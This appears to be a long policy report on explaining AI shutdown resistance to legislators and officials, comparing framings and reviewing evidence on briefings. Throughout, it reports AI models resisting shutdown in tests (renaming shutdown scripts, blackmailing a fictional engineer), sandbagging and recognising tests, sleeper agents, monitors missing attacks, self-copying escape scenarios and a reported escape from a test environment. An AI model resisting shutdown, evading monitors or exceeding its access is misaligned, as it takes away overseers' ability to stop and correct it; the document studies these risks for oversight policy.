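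People sympathise with a worker who stays late to finish a job, so comparing an AI system to one can make its resistance to shutdown sound conscientious. In one version of its test, Google DeepMind warned Gemini that it must comply with a shutdown notice. Some of the remaining failures were innocent, such as looking through the files, but in others Gemini tried to rename the shutdown program or remove the permission that let it run. This is more like a worker disabling the fire alarm to finish a report.

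A human worker knows without being told that a fire alarm outranks a report. With an AI system, someone has to establish this through training or instructions and then find out whether it worked. Nor does the comparison cover every result. The models that protected another model from shutdown were failing at the job they had been given, so eagerness to finish it can't be the explanation. For the maths tests alone, a briefer might say:

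Some AI models acted like workers so set on finishing a job that they tampered with the order to stop. Clear instructions made this rare in most models, but not all.

### "Grown, not built"

Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee told the Lords that modern AI systems are not built piece by piece, like a machine, "but grown". She added that "no one, not even the initial AI developers, understand the AI they create." The first remark matches ControlAI's slogan, but the second overstates it.

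"Grown, not built" explains how a system could behave in a way that nobody asked for, and why an engineer can't rule this out by reading the code. The parliamentarians who were surprised to hear that no one had programmed shutdown resistance lacked this explanation. It should lead an official to ask how a company knows what its model will do when someone tells it to stop, since the company didn't program that behavior. Only test results can answer that question well. The phrase doesn't, however, convey any of the five premises about goals and shutdown.

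Foster's version presents limited understanding as none. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park overclaimed less when he quoted Dario Amodei's guess of 3%, which was an offhand podcast remark, not a measurement. Developers can measure how a model behaves, but they can't trace a given action back to its cause. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes a more exact version from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who wrote in October 2026 that companies cannot attribute a model's behaviour to specific training data or to particular settings of its weights.

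It is true that no engineer programmed the resistance. García Martínez adds that the behaviour results from leading experts not knowing how to prevent it, but not knowing how to prevent something does not cause it. Anthropic's training experiments also made blackmail in its tests much rarer, so "do not know how to prevent" should be "cannot yet reliably prevent". "Nobody programmed it" can also sound like an excuse, but the developers chose the training, and an official can hold them responsible for its results.

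Another drawback of the word "grown" is that it can suggest that models try to stay alive, as living things do. *Existential Indifference (2026)* argues that the self-preserving behaviour in experiments most likely reflects a statistical pattern in training data full of human self-preservation, rather than reasoning from the models' goals. That is plausible for the blackmail tests, where Anthropic's researchers suspected something similar. It fits the maths tests less well, because the models there stopped resisting once the work was done. A briefer should treat the cause as unsettled, because the two explanations call for different remedies. Saving an agent's work removes an instrumental reason to stay on, but it would do nothing about a habit learned from human writing.

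An accurate version takes three sentences:

Nobody wrote an instruction telling these systems to resist being switched off. Developers shape a model through training, which can make resistance rarer, but they still have to test the finished model to find out what it does.

### The insider who may err or be compromised

On 10 October 2026 Nadella published an essay on X called "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", according to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general.) The essay compares a powerful model to an employee with access to important systems. Nadella wrote that companies should guard against such a model because any capable actor with that much access can make mistakes or be compromised, not because models "are necessarily malicious".

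Officials already know how organisations handle this risk. They limit what each person can open, keep records, require a second signature for large payments, and cancel passes on the day someone leaves. None of these precautions depends on a theory of what the person wants. An official who thinks of an AI agent in this way will ask what it has access to, who can withdraw that access, and whether it can give itself more. On the last question, Nadella says a model should have no power to extend its own permissions or override the safeguards on its actions.

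Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" that always lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the brake would not rely on the model to recognise its own mistake. That makes it an external cut-off rather than a request to stop, a distinction that few short explanations convey.

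This explanation leaves out the instrumental argument. An insider who has made a mistake will usually stop when someone points it out, and one tricked by criminals may be glad to stop. A goal-directed system could have a reason to carry on even when it has made no error and nobody has tampered with it, because it has not finished its task. Nadella's precautions would help in that case too, but an official who knows only about mistakes and tampering might think that a well-tested, well-guarded model no longer needs them.

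A human insider also worries about prison and can be in only one place at a time. Nadella suggests having a separate model or another independent mechanism check high-impact actions, as an organisation would have a second member of staff do. The tests in which models inflated each other's scores are a reason to try out that arrangement before relying on it.

"An authorised person should always be able to" stop a model is a demand, but a hurried listener may take it as a description of how things are. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) also notes that Microsoft supplies models and infrastructure to corporate customers, and that advice to use several models and build controls around them suits such a company well, though the advice is still good. According to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An ‘Insider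 Risk’*, Nadella wrote that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least".

Of all the short framings, this one probably gives officials the most to work with, because its precautions make sense even to someone who rejects the instrumental argument. It needs one addition:

Officials can think of a powerful AI system as an employee with keys to the building. It may make a mistake, be tricked, or have a reason to carry on when they want it to stop, which is a reason to keep the means of stopping it out of its reach.

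### The opponent who would not allow it

Fairfax told the Lords that people talk about unplugging AI, "but they simply would not allow us to pull the plug out." He recommended the film *Ex Machina*, which he summed up as the story of an AI that stops people from unplugging it. In the film, a humanoid robot that expects its maker to switch it off wins the sympathy of a visitor, who helps it get out. The film is a better illustration than his summary, which leaves out the specific way the robot gets around the off switch, by persuading a person to help.

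"They" in Fairfax's sentence refers to the superintelligent systems that the companies were trying to build. "Would not allow" is a forecast about those systems, but people repeating it can easily change it to "will not allow" or "does not allow". The Library's note for the debate said experts agreed that AI systems were not then capable of undermining human control. As of October 2026, METR still judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, mainly because of what the models could not do.

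Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described how an AI might survive an attempt to switch it off. In a CBS News interview reported in Exame's *Por que não dá para simplesmente 'desligar a IA da tomada'* (2026), he said that pulling the plug would fail because the AI might be copying itself to other computers. It could make 10,000 copies that work together, and if people disconnected half of them, the other half would go on multiplying. The remaining 5,000 copies could double before the next round of disconnections, but only if they found another 5,000 sets of machines able to run a very large model without anyone noticing the bill. Coxon's version is more useful than Fairfax's because an official can ask an expert where the copies would run and who would see them.

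Coxon then compared the scenario to *The Terminator* and concluded that a super-advanced intelligence would be smart enough to kill us. The opponent framing conveys well that a capable system might foresee a shutdown and be able to affect it, but it assumes without justification that the system would want to. Lord Clement-Jones similarly overclaimed when he told the Lords that, according to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, AI systems "have chosen their own preservation over human safety". In tests with few other options, some models took harmful steps that would have kept them running. His wording presents this as a settled preference, but the maths tests are evidence against a strong one.

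Baroness Kidron said AI would evade control because people had built systems "in which no one is responsible" and nobody can see what is happening or step in quickly enough, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Her example was dependence on foreign suppliers. The Ministry of Defence had that week awarded the American company Palantir a £240 million contract to support operational decisions, and she argued that the state could no longer credibly switch supplier in security, critical industries and sensitive departments.

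Kidron's framing leads an official to ask who would give the order to switch a system off, how that person would know it was needed, and whether the department could carry on afterwards. These questions matter for any off switch, and officials can answer them without a forecast about superintelligence. The mistake is in the word "not", which treats confused responsibility and a system with a reason to interfere as rival dangers. They can occur together, and a system could interfere most easily where nobody was in charge of watching it. A version that keeps what is right in her point is "AI could evade human control without being especially clever, if no one is responsible for stopping it."

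A film gives a minister something easy to wave away. Leong dismissed science fiction and described the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and its funding of up to £15 million for research into keeping AI controllable. This was relevant, but it did not address whether anyone could pull the plug. A briefer who wants an answer to that could leave out the cinema and say:

A system far more capable than today's might be able to stop people from switching it off, for example by running copies on machines those people don't control or by persuading someone to help it. Whether it would try depends on its goals and training.

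### The blackmail story

Goldsmith told the Lords that people had "already had a glimpse of what losing control looks like". He said that, in an experiment, an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail the engineer managing it when told that it was going to be shut down. He did not say that the company, the engineer and the engineer's affair were all invented, so a listener could easily picture a real engineer at Anthropic opening a threatening email. The Library's note had included this qualification, describing such tests as set in "a hypothetical corporate environment".

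Other details had changed as well. In the best-known version, the model worked out from the emails that it would be shut down, rather than being told directly. The researchers never lost control, since they set up each run and could have ended it at any time.

The blackmail story conveys that a system can find out about a planned shutdown and can use whatever it has access to, two premises that the coffee robot leaves out. A sensible official will ask what an agent in the department's own email system might find there and what it could do with that information. The story also invites the less useful question of whether AI is malicious, because blackmail is a deliberate crime.

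Anthropic's researchers wanted something vivid for policymakers, and vivid stories lose their conditions quickly. It helps to build the condition into the plot, so that nobody can retell the story without it. A quick check is whether the listener asks what happened to the engineer. If so, the retelling has failed. This one should pass:

Testers put an AI model in a fictional company scenario, where it learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it. The model threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. The testers had left it few other options. The developer's newer models no longer do this in that test, though they may still fail in other ways.

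### Bridges, drugs, aircraft and reactors

ControlAI's engineering comparison is the only one of these framings presented as an argument. García Martínez reasons that AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, which have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should meet them too. A bridge has to bear several times its maximum expected load. A new drug has to pass several phases of trials. Manufacturers stress-test every component of an aircraft, and a regulator certifies it before it carries passengers. García Martínez warns that the conversation can turn into one about bridges. Goldsmith applied the idea to the off switch when he asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, "as with nuclear power plants". Leong did not answer that in the debate, though he offered to write to peers whose questions he had not reached.

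An official who accepts the comparison with bridge-building doesn't have to believe that any AI system will resist being switched off. The comparison puts the burden on the company to show that its stop mechanism works, which makes it useful for judging sales claims. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, and promises that "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". By the standards of bridge-building, the company should be able to say how hard the agents in its tests tried to evade the order.

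The comparison is less reliable about what the proof would look like. Unlike a brake, a goal-directed system might behave differently when tested, if it can distinguish a test from real use and complying in the test helps it later. The Library's note mentions a related possibility called sandbagging, in which a system underperforms on tests to hide what it can do. Gemini's reasoning in the maths tests already included suspicions that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle.

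A perfect test record can be weaker evidence for an AI system than for a brake, because the system may recognise that it is being tested. Suppose engineers apply a brake 30,000 times and it never fails. If the tests resemble normal use, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 10,000 times (roughly three divided by the number of tests). Now suppose an AI system complies in 30,000 shutdown tests but recognises 99% of them as tests. If it always complies when it recognises a test, those runs provide no evidence of what it would do in a real emergency. Only the other 300 do, and they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit for the brake. The testers would not know which 300 these were, or that the system had recognised 99% of the tests. If it recognised every test, no number of passes would show that it would comply in a real emergency.

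Bridges also fail through load, weather and wear, which do not search for weak points, whereas an AI system looking for a route to its goal may find the one gap its designers missed. Locks are a closer comparison, because a good way to test a lock is to have a skilled person try to open it. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In its own test, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks against its monitoring, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. No aviation regulator would accept an alarm with that record, but the attacks were specially designed to be hard to catch, so the monitoring presumably does better in everyday use.

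The engineering standard therefore suits some parts of an off switch better than others. Engineers can test a relay that cuts the power to a row of servers much as they would test a brake. They can't test in the same way whether a model will obey a stop request, or whether it has found a way to keep a copy running elsewhere. To check these things, a company needs people who attack the system, and tests that the system can't easily recognise as tests.

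Goldsmith's nuclear example contains a good idea that he didn't have time to develop fully. In many reactors, the control rods drop into the core if the power fails, so a fault tends to cause a shutdown instead of preventing one. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed something comparable for AI, using chips that stop working without a valid licence. A system running on such chips would need repeated permission to continue, so it would gain nothing by blocking an order to stop. The think tank says that existing versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that every country with access to the chips would have to cooperate.

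Anyone who objects that AI is much less predictable than a bridge has found a real flaw in the comparison, but it is hardly a reason to ask for less proof. A briefer can say as much:

Engineers have to prove that a train's brakes work before the train carries passengers. An AI system's off switch should meet at least that standard, and it needs tougher tests because an AI system, unlike a brake, might recognize when it is being tested.

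### "Just unplug it", and other understatements

In remarks reported by Axios in 2026, President Trump said of AI systems, "We always have something to stop them." He added, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Like Fairfax, Trump was picturing a robot, but he drew the opposite conclusion.

There is a true statement inside "just unplug it". Thierry Poibeau, of France's national research centre CNRS, told AFP that the idea of one button for all AI is misleading, but that people can switch off a specific system if they control the machines and services it depends on. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, separates a centralised system that depends entirely on its operator, for which a kill switch is possible in theory and in practice, from arrangements in which AI programs have permission to control other software, files and machines. tv3.lt carries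 both views. A fair version would be:

An operator can shut down an AI system that runs only on the operator's own machines, as long as someone notices the problem in time and people can manage without the system. A system with copies or influence elsewhere is much harder to stop.

Governments can also mislead by saying that AI cannot be switched off. When the British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026, LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models in the UK would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This sounds like Fairfax's warning, but the reason given is that models can be developed and used abroad, not that they might resist shutdown. The statement also does not address Clement-Jones's amendment, which would have given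 the state a new power to direct an emergency shutdown. It would have been clearer, though harder to defend, for a minister to say that Britain cannot switch off models running abroad and that the government did not want the power to shut down those running in the UK.

"It was only a contrived test" is a common reply to the blackmail story. The description is accurate and the word "only" is not. Testers contrive car crashes too, because waiting for real ones would be worse. The critic is entitled to say this much:

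The test was artificial, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how often this would happen at work. It does show that the model was capable of the behaviour, and a company should be able to explain what has changed since.

Google DeepMind's result has given rise to a more sophisticated understatement, that the models resisted "only" because their instructions were ambiguous. Google DeepMind does consider its results better evidence of accident risk than of models pursuing an agenda of their own. But it also calls the original finding a legitimate concern, because a user can hardly be sure that instructions cover every situation an agent may meet. Anyone who has helped to draft a law will recognise the problem. Ambiguity is the normal condition of instructions, so a system that behaves well only when they are perfectly clear will sometimes behave badly. Nor is ambiguity the whole story,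 since in Palisade's tests Grok 4 resisted in most runs despite a plain instruction to comply. A more accurate summary is:

In one set of tests, three models stopped resisting once their instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Operators should give that instruction and test whether it works, because in other tests a clear instruction was not always enough.

García Martínez tells briefers, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She means that a message should be the same for every audience. The advice also works as a test of wording, because an official will shorten whatever a briefer says, and the shortened version should still be true. Many claims on both sides fail this test before anyone has shortened them:

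| What people say | Fault | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Any AI would resist being switched off." | Too strong | Many goals would give a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown. Other things it gives weight to can outweigh that reason. |
| "AI has a survival instinct." | Too strong | Some models have interfered with a shutdown in tests. Nobody has shown that they value their own survival. |
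| "AI systems are already refusing to let us turn them off." | Too strong | Some models have ignored or blocked a request to stop. The testers could still have cut them off from outside. |
| "The smarter the AI, the harder it will fight." | Too strong | A more capable system may have more ways to interfere. Whether it uses them depends on its goals and training. |
| "It's a computer program, so it can't want anything." | Too weak | A program can choose actions that keep it running because they help with its task, whether or not it wants anything. |
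| "We've told it to allow shutdown." | Too weak | A clear instruction makes compliance much more likely. It does not guarantee it. |
| "It passed every shutdown test." | Too weak | It complied in those tests. The result says less about real use if the system could recognise them. |
| "It has a kill switch." | Too weak | Someone can send an order to stop. Ask what the system could do to block it, and which copies the order reaches. |

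## Evidence that briefings change what officials think and do

Briefings have helped persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. But nobody seems to have measured whether a briefing makes officials less willing to accept assurances that an AI system can be switched off, or which framing works best. The available evidence is one campaign's records, some experiments on other subjects, and what legislators said and did after hearing about shutdown tests or real accidents.

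### What ControlAI's figures measure

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed 70-odd parliamentarians, and about one in three of them had publicly backed ControlAI's statement. By February 2026, after 140 first briefings (14 of them with staff only), the statement had over 100 supporters. Writing for ControlAI a month later, Andrea (2026) reported that about half of the British lawmakers the group briefs go on to support its campaign.

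When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staff, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The signatures it later received are enough to show that they were wrong, even without a comparison group.

The effect of the briefings themselves is harder to determine. People who accept an unsolicited invitation to discuss AI for 45 minutes are probably more worried about it than people who ignore one. Some parliamentarians signed without a meeting, and others who had a meeting might have signed anyway. The rise from a third to a half may reflect a better pitch, but García Martínez reports that recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 signatures because MPs saw colleagues they trusted on the list.

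Each meeting also combines several kinds of persuasion. García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask "How so?" She prefers to quote the 2023 warning by scientists and company heads and hand over the list of signatories, which has prompted "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." This probably works, but an official persuaded by the list has learned who is worried, not why a system might interfere with its off switch. She also brings press articles and a YouGov poll in which 79% of respondents wanted a British AI regulator. She chooses among these by watching how people react and has not tested them against each other.

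ControlAI's statement cites the 2023 warning, says superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It does not mention switching anything off, so an MP could sign it out of fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, while still believing that engineers can always cut the power.

The parliamentarians' comments in the meetings are more relevant to the off switch. Their surprise that no engineer had programmed shutdown resistance suggests that they learned something, though nobody checked whether they remembered it a month later. The parliamentarian who said a company's board would stop an unacceptably dangerous system was relying on people with authority to act. García Martínez suggests asking in reply whether boards always work perfectly. Someone who answers no has a sound reason to doubt assurances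 about an off switch, without having heard anything about a system's goals.

Other people she met were defeatist. They asked how governments that could not even remove videos of suicides from the internet could manage something as powerful as AI. These officials may already doubt that an off switch would work, but that doubt gives them no reason to act.

García Martínez also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to say a meeting was a waste of time. She therefore judges success by signatures, introductions to colleagues and offers to sponsor events. These actions are better evidence than compliments, but they don't show what a parliamentarian now believes about shutdown.

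### Supporters and critics of the campaign

The most detailed assessment of ControlAI's work in Parliament is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. It is not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff, and because ControlAI had a chance to comment on a draft. The writers disclose all this in the post and invite criticism.

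One comparison covers ControlAI and eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had gained 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year, with about three staff briefing politicians. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, had gained 246 in five and a half years, or about 45 a year.

The comparison looks different if only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI's total of 125 includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about 46 are MPs, or roughly 35 a year. The assessment fairly points out that the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a popular cause, while few people in Parliament knew about superintelligence when ControlAI started. But a count of signatures can't show how many signatories understood the argument.

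Some of ControlAI's critics share its fears. They say the House of Lords has little power and debates several subjects every working day, so two debates on superintelligence are not much of an achievement. They would be more impressed if many of the politicians ControlAI briefed had made AI takeover one of their main causes. Some also doubt that campaigning for a ban does more good than winning support for the AI Security Institute and better testing. ControlAI's defenders reply that experts had said politicians would not listen to talk of extinction at all. The signatures prove those experts wrong, but they don't show that ControlAI's approach is better than the alternatives.

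The figures lgonza gathered also show that ControlAI has had little contact with ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. Ministers decide whether to accept a company's answer when a backbencher asks about an off switch.

The campaign's clearest effect on the off-switch debate is amendment NC12, the British proposal for emergency shutdown powers. Alex Sobel, who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and its backers included at least two other signatories of the statement. A campaign that doubts people could control superintelligence therefore helped to produce a request for an off switch. These positions are consistent because a switch could still stop less capable systems, but the amendment shows that persuading officials of the danger may not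 make them doubt that an off switch would work.

### Experiments with legislators

No published experiment appears to compare ways of explaining shutdown resistance, or loss of control more generally, to officials or their staff. The closest study, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), tested emails about AI. In late 2021, the researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly choosing which version each received. Some emails told a story, others offered expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. One of the stories was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

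Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain description, and expert information by 28%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition. The study counted clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, as engagement. The result therefore suggests that a briefer can use a story to get an official's attention, but it doesn't show whether the official will then understand the subject. The study also predates ChatGPT.

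The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran experiments with in-person briefings, though not about AI. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) describes his work as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern US state. In 2015 he prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, explaining four randomly chosen bills to each. Each legislator got a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. For every 20 legislators briefed, about one extra legislator cosponsored a bill.

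*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that policy information raised total cosponsorship 60% above the usual rate. It reduced support for one bill that the research criticised, which suggests that legislators were responding to the content of the reports and not just being polite.

Zelizer's figure of one in 20 and ControlAI's one in two measure different things. Because Zelizer chose the bills at random, he could subtract the legislators who would have cosponsored anyway. ControlAI's figure includes everyone who signed after a meeting, whatever the reason. Zelizer's bills also mostly concerned uncontroversial matters such as help for veterans. A briefing on AI might have less effect because lobbyists have already been working on the issue, or more because many officials know so little about it.

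Who briefs legislators may matter as much as how the briefing is worded. In four experiments in two US states between 2016 and 2018, *Limits of Lobbying* found that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. If this also holds for AI, a note from the House of Lords Library may influence legislators more than a visit from ControlAI or Anthropic. That would be good, because the Library's note on superintelligence kept qualifications that several speakers in the debate dropped.

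Voters can influence legislators too. *Call Your Legislator* found that contact from constituents about a bill substantially affected how randomly chosen Michigan legislators voted. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza estimates that these emails led directly to only five to ten signatures, so they do not explain most of the campaign's support, but they may have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting.

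### Substitutes from the public

Studies of the public can suggest what to test on officials, but they can't replace those tests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The reported statistics imply a sample of somewhat under 100 people. Those who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38).

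A 20-point rise in one evening is large, but the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people who start at 50% are not typical. Because the event combined a talk with a conversation, the survey can't show which arguments worked. Attendees may also have raised their estimates of the danger without understanding it better.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closer to testing wording. Researchers asked members of the public what AI was, showed them one of several definitions, and asked again. About 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions helped people see that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to describe it as sentient or conscious. This could help with officials who assume that only a conscious machine would resist shutdown. However, people who now see AI as a pattern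 detector may find it harder to imagine why it would interfere with an off switch, so a briefer would still have to explain the role of goals.

### What Congress made of the blackmail test

In June 2025, members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed shutdown tests with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that had run them. Clark described Anthropic's blackmail test and made clear that the situation was fictional and extreme (*Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, hearing transcript, 2025).

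Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had already played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army". He asked about a related experiment in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to save itself. Clark began to explain that researchers put models into edge cases. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," and Clark replied, "Correct," so the qualifications were lost within seconds, even with an expert in the room.

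Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, stressed that the blackmail had happened in an experiment and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, and suggested studying Chinese models for the same behaviour. This was weak reassurance, since publishing a fault doesn't fix it. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, also objected that Clark hadn't explained why Dunn shouldn't worry. Clark could have said that Anthropic could stop the test model at any time, but that nobody could yet promise the same for much more capable systems. Neither Dunn nor Krishnamoorthi asked about that. Dunn instead asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for months and then another. Clark said that research had shown such "sleeper agents" to be possible, and that they were very hard to detect. Dunn replied that he was "not sure I feel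 a lot better".

The test results did frighten people. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". But he concluded that America had to win the AI race, and asked whether attention to safety might slow the country down. Members of both parties were adamant that the United States must lead, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. The bill that came out of the hearing, described in The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025), would keep Chinese systems out of the federal government. Krishnamoorthi was also working on a bill to require that very advanced AI be aligned with human values.

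Clark had encouraged the emphasis on China by saying of the blackmail risk, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." Nobody asked him the basis for his assurance that the risk could be managed at home. The hearing was about China, and most members treated the tests as part of that subject.

By April 2026 lawmakers were voicing their fear more openly. Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that at a House roundtable Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Another Republican, John McGuire, worried that an AI might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it considered the action immoral. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place. Members also worried about energy use and about chatbots handling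 government data. Such alarm doesn't lead to any particular conclusion about off switches.

### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* calls the intrusion the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI. People detected and contained it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests.

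The models in these incidents got into machines that they should not have entered and that their developers didn't control, which bears on whether a shutdown order would reach every copy of a system. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the models blocked an order to stop, so these were not cases of shutdown resistance.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which ControlAI also supports, two days after the OpenAI incident was disclosed. A Senate proposal for a mandatory switch reached the floor in September. Lieu argues for requiring a switch by warning that powerful AI systems can "even resist human intervention" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). But a system that resists intervention might also resist the switch, so an official could instead have taken the incident as a reason to doubt assurances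 that an off switch would work.

At a Senate hearing on 30 July (Senate Commerce Committee, *Intelligent Networks*, 2026), Maria Cantwell called for more security. She concluded that federal agencies and national laboratories should lead the testing of advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Bernie Sanders wrote to three companies, "Stop building machines that humans cannot control" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify*).

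Some House Democrats asked more searching questions. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they sent OpenAI 23, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. By early September, OpenAI had told House Democrats that it was building an automated shutdown capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Officials could next ask whether the shutdown would work on a model that had already left the company's machines.

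Legislators seem to have acted much faster after the incident than they had in response to arguments. ControlAI needed more than a year to collect its first 100 signatures, while the kill-switch bill appeared within two days of the incident. But the bill included definitions, penalties and appeals, so its sponsors had probably done much of the drafting already. Moran had also observed at the June 2025 hearing, a year before the incident, that in modern AI no programmer writes each rule and "the system itself effectively writes the rules", which is close to what ControlAI means by "grown, not built".

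In Britain, Sobel's amendment came four months before the incident, and the government still rejected a kill switch two months after it. García Martínez partly credits events for her campaign's progress. She says tools for making sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate.

These few cases suggest that an event can make officials act, and that the arguments they already know influence what they ask for. If so, briefing officials before an accident may matter a great deal, but the effect may not show until afterwards. An official who has heard only that AI is dangerous will probably ask for an off switch, while one who also knows how an off switch can fail might ask for a switch the system can't reach and for proof that it works.

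### A study that would settle which framing works

A useful study would give officials and their staff one of four short briefings, chosen at random. Three could explain the incentive to avoid shutdown, one using the coffee robot, one the insider with keys to the building and one the blackmail test, each in its accurate version. The fourth would cover another AI topic and serve as the comparison. The briefings should be equally long, and the same nonpartisan staff should deliver all four, so that a likeable briefer doesn't make one framing look better.

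Researchers would have to assign briefings by office rather than by individual, because Zelizer found in experiments that briefing one legislator also influenced the colleague who shared the office. LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019) puts this indirect effect at 80% of the direct one, and Zelizer later put it at about 60%. At 60%, a briefing that changed views by 10 percentage points would appear to change them by only 4 if everyone in the comparison group shared an office with someone who had been briefed.

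Evaluations should mainly measure whether officials can tell a good off-switch assurance from a bad one. Officials could read claims from two fictional companies. One says it stopped every copy of its model from outside in an unannounced drill, on machines the model could not control. The other says it has instructed its model to accept shutdown. A good briefing should make officials doubt the second company's assurance more than the first's. If they doubt both equally, the briefing may only have frightened them. Officials should also say whether they agree with an overclaim, such as "any AI would resist being switched off".

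Six weeks later, the researchers could ask each participant to explain the argument to a colleague, and count how many of its conditions the explanation included. They could also track the questions participants asked companies and ministers over the next year, which would be the best evidence that a briefing had changed what officials do.

The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose half the officials who hear one framing can tell the two assurances apart, and 65% of those who hear another can. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is approximately

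n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where p is 0.5 and q is 0.65. This gives about 170 offices for each briefing, or some 670 for all four, with one person answering from each office. Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states. A study of that size could compare only two framings, and would reliably detect only a gap of about 24 points. But 670 is about one in eleven of the offices that received the 2021 emails about AI, so a large study is feasible if staff can take part.

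ControlAI could run a smaller version at almost no cost. García Martínez advises briefers to keep about 80% of a pitch constant and use the rest to try new angles and examples. Choosing the new part by coin toss and recording the results would make this an experiment. The group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026. Splitting that many people evenly between two framings would be enough to detect a gap of about 17 percentage points in the share who sign. By asking two or three questions about the off switch at the end of each meeting, ControlAI could also find out what the signatories had understood.
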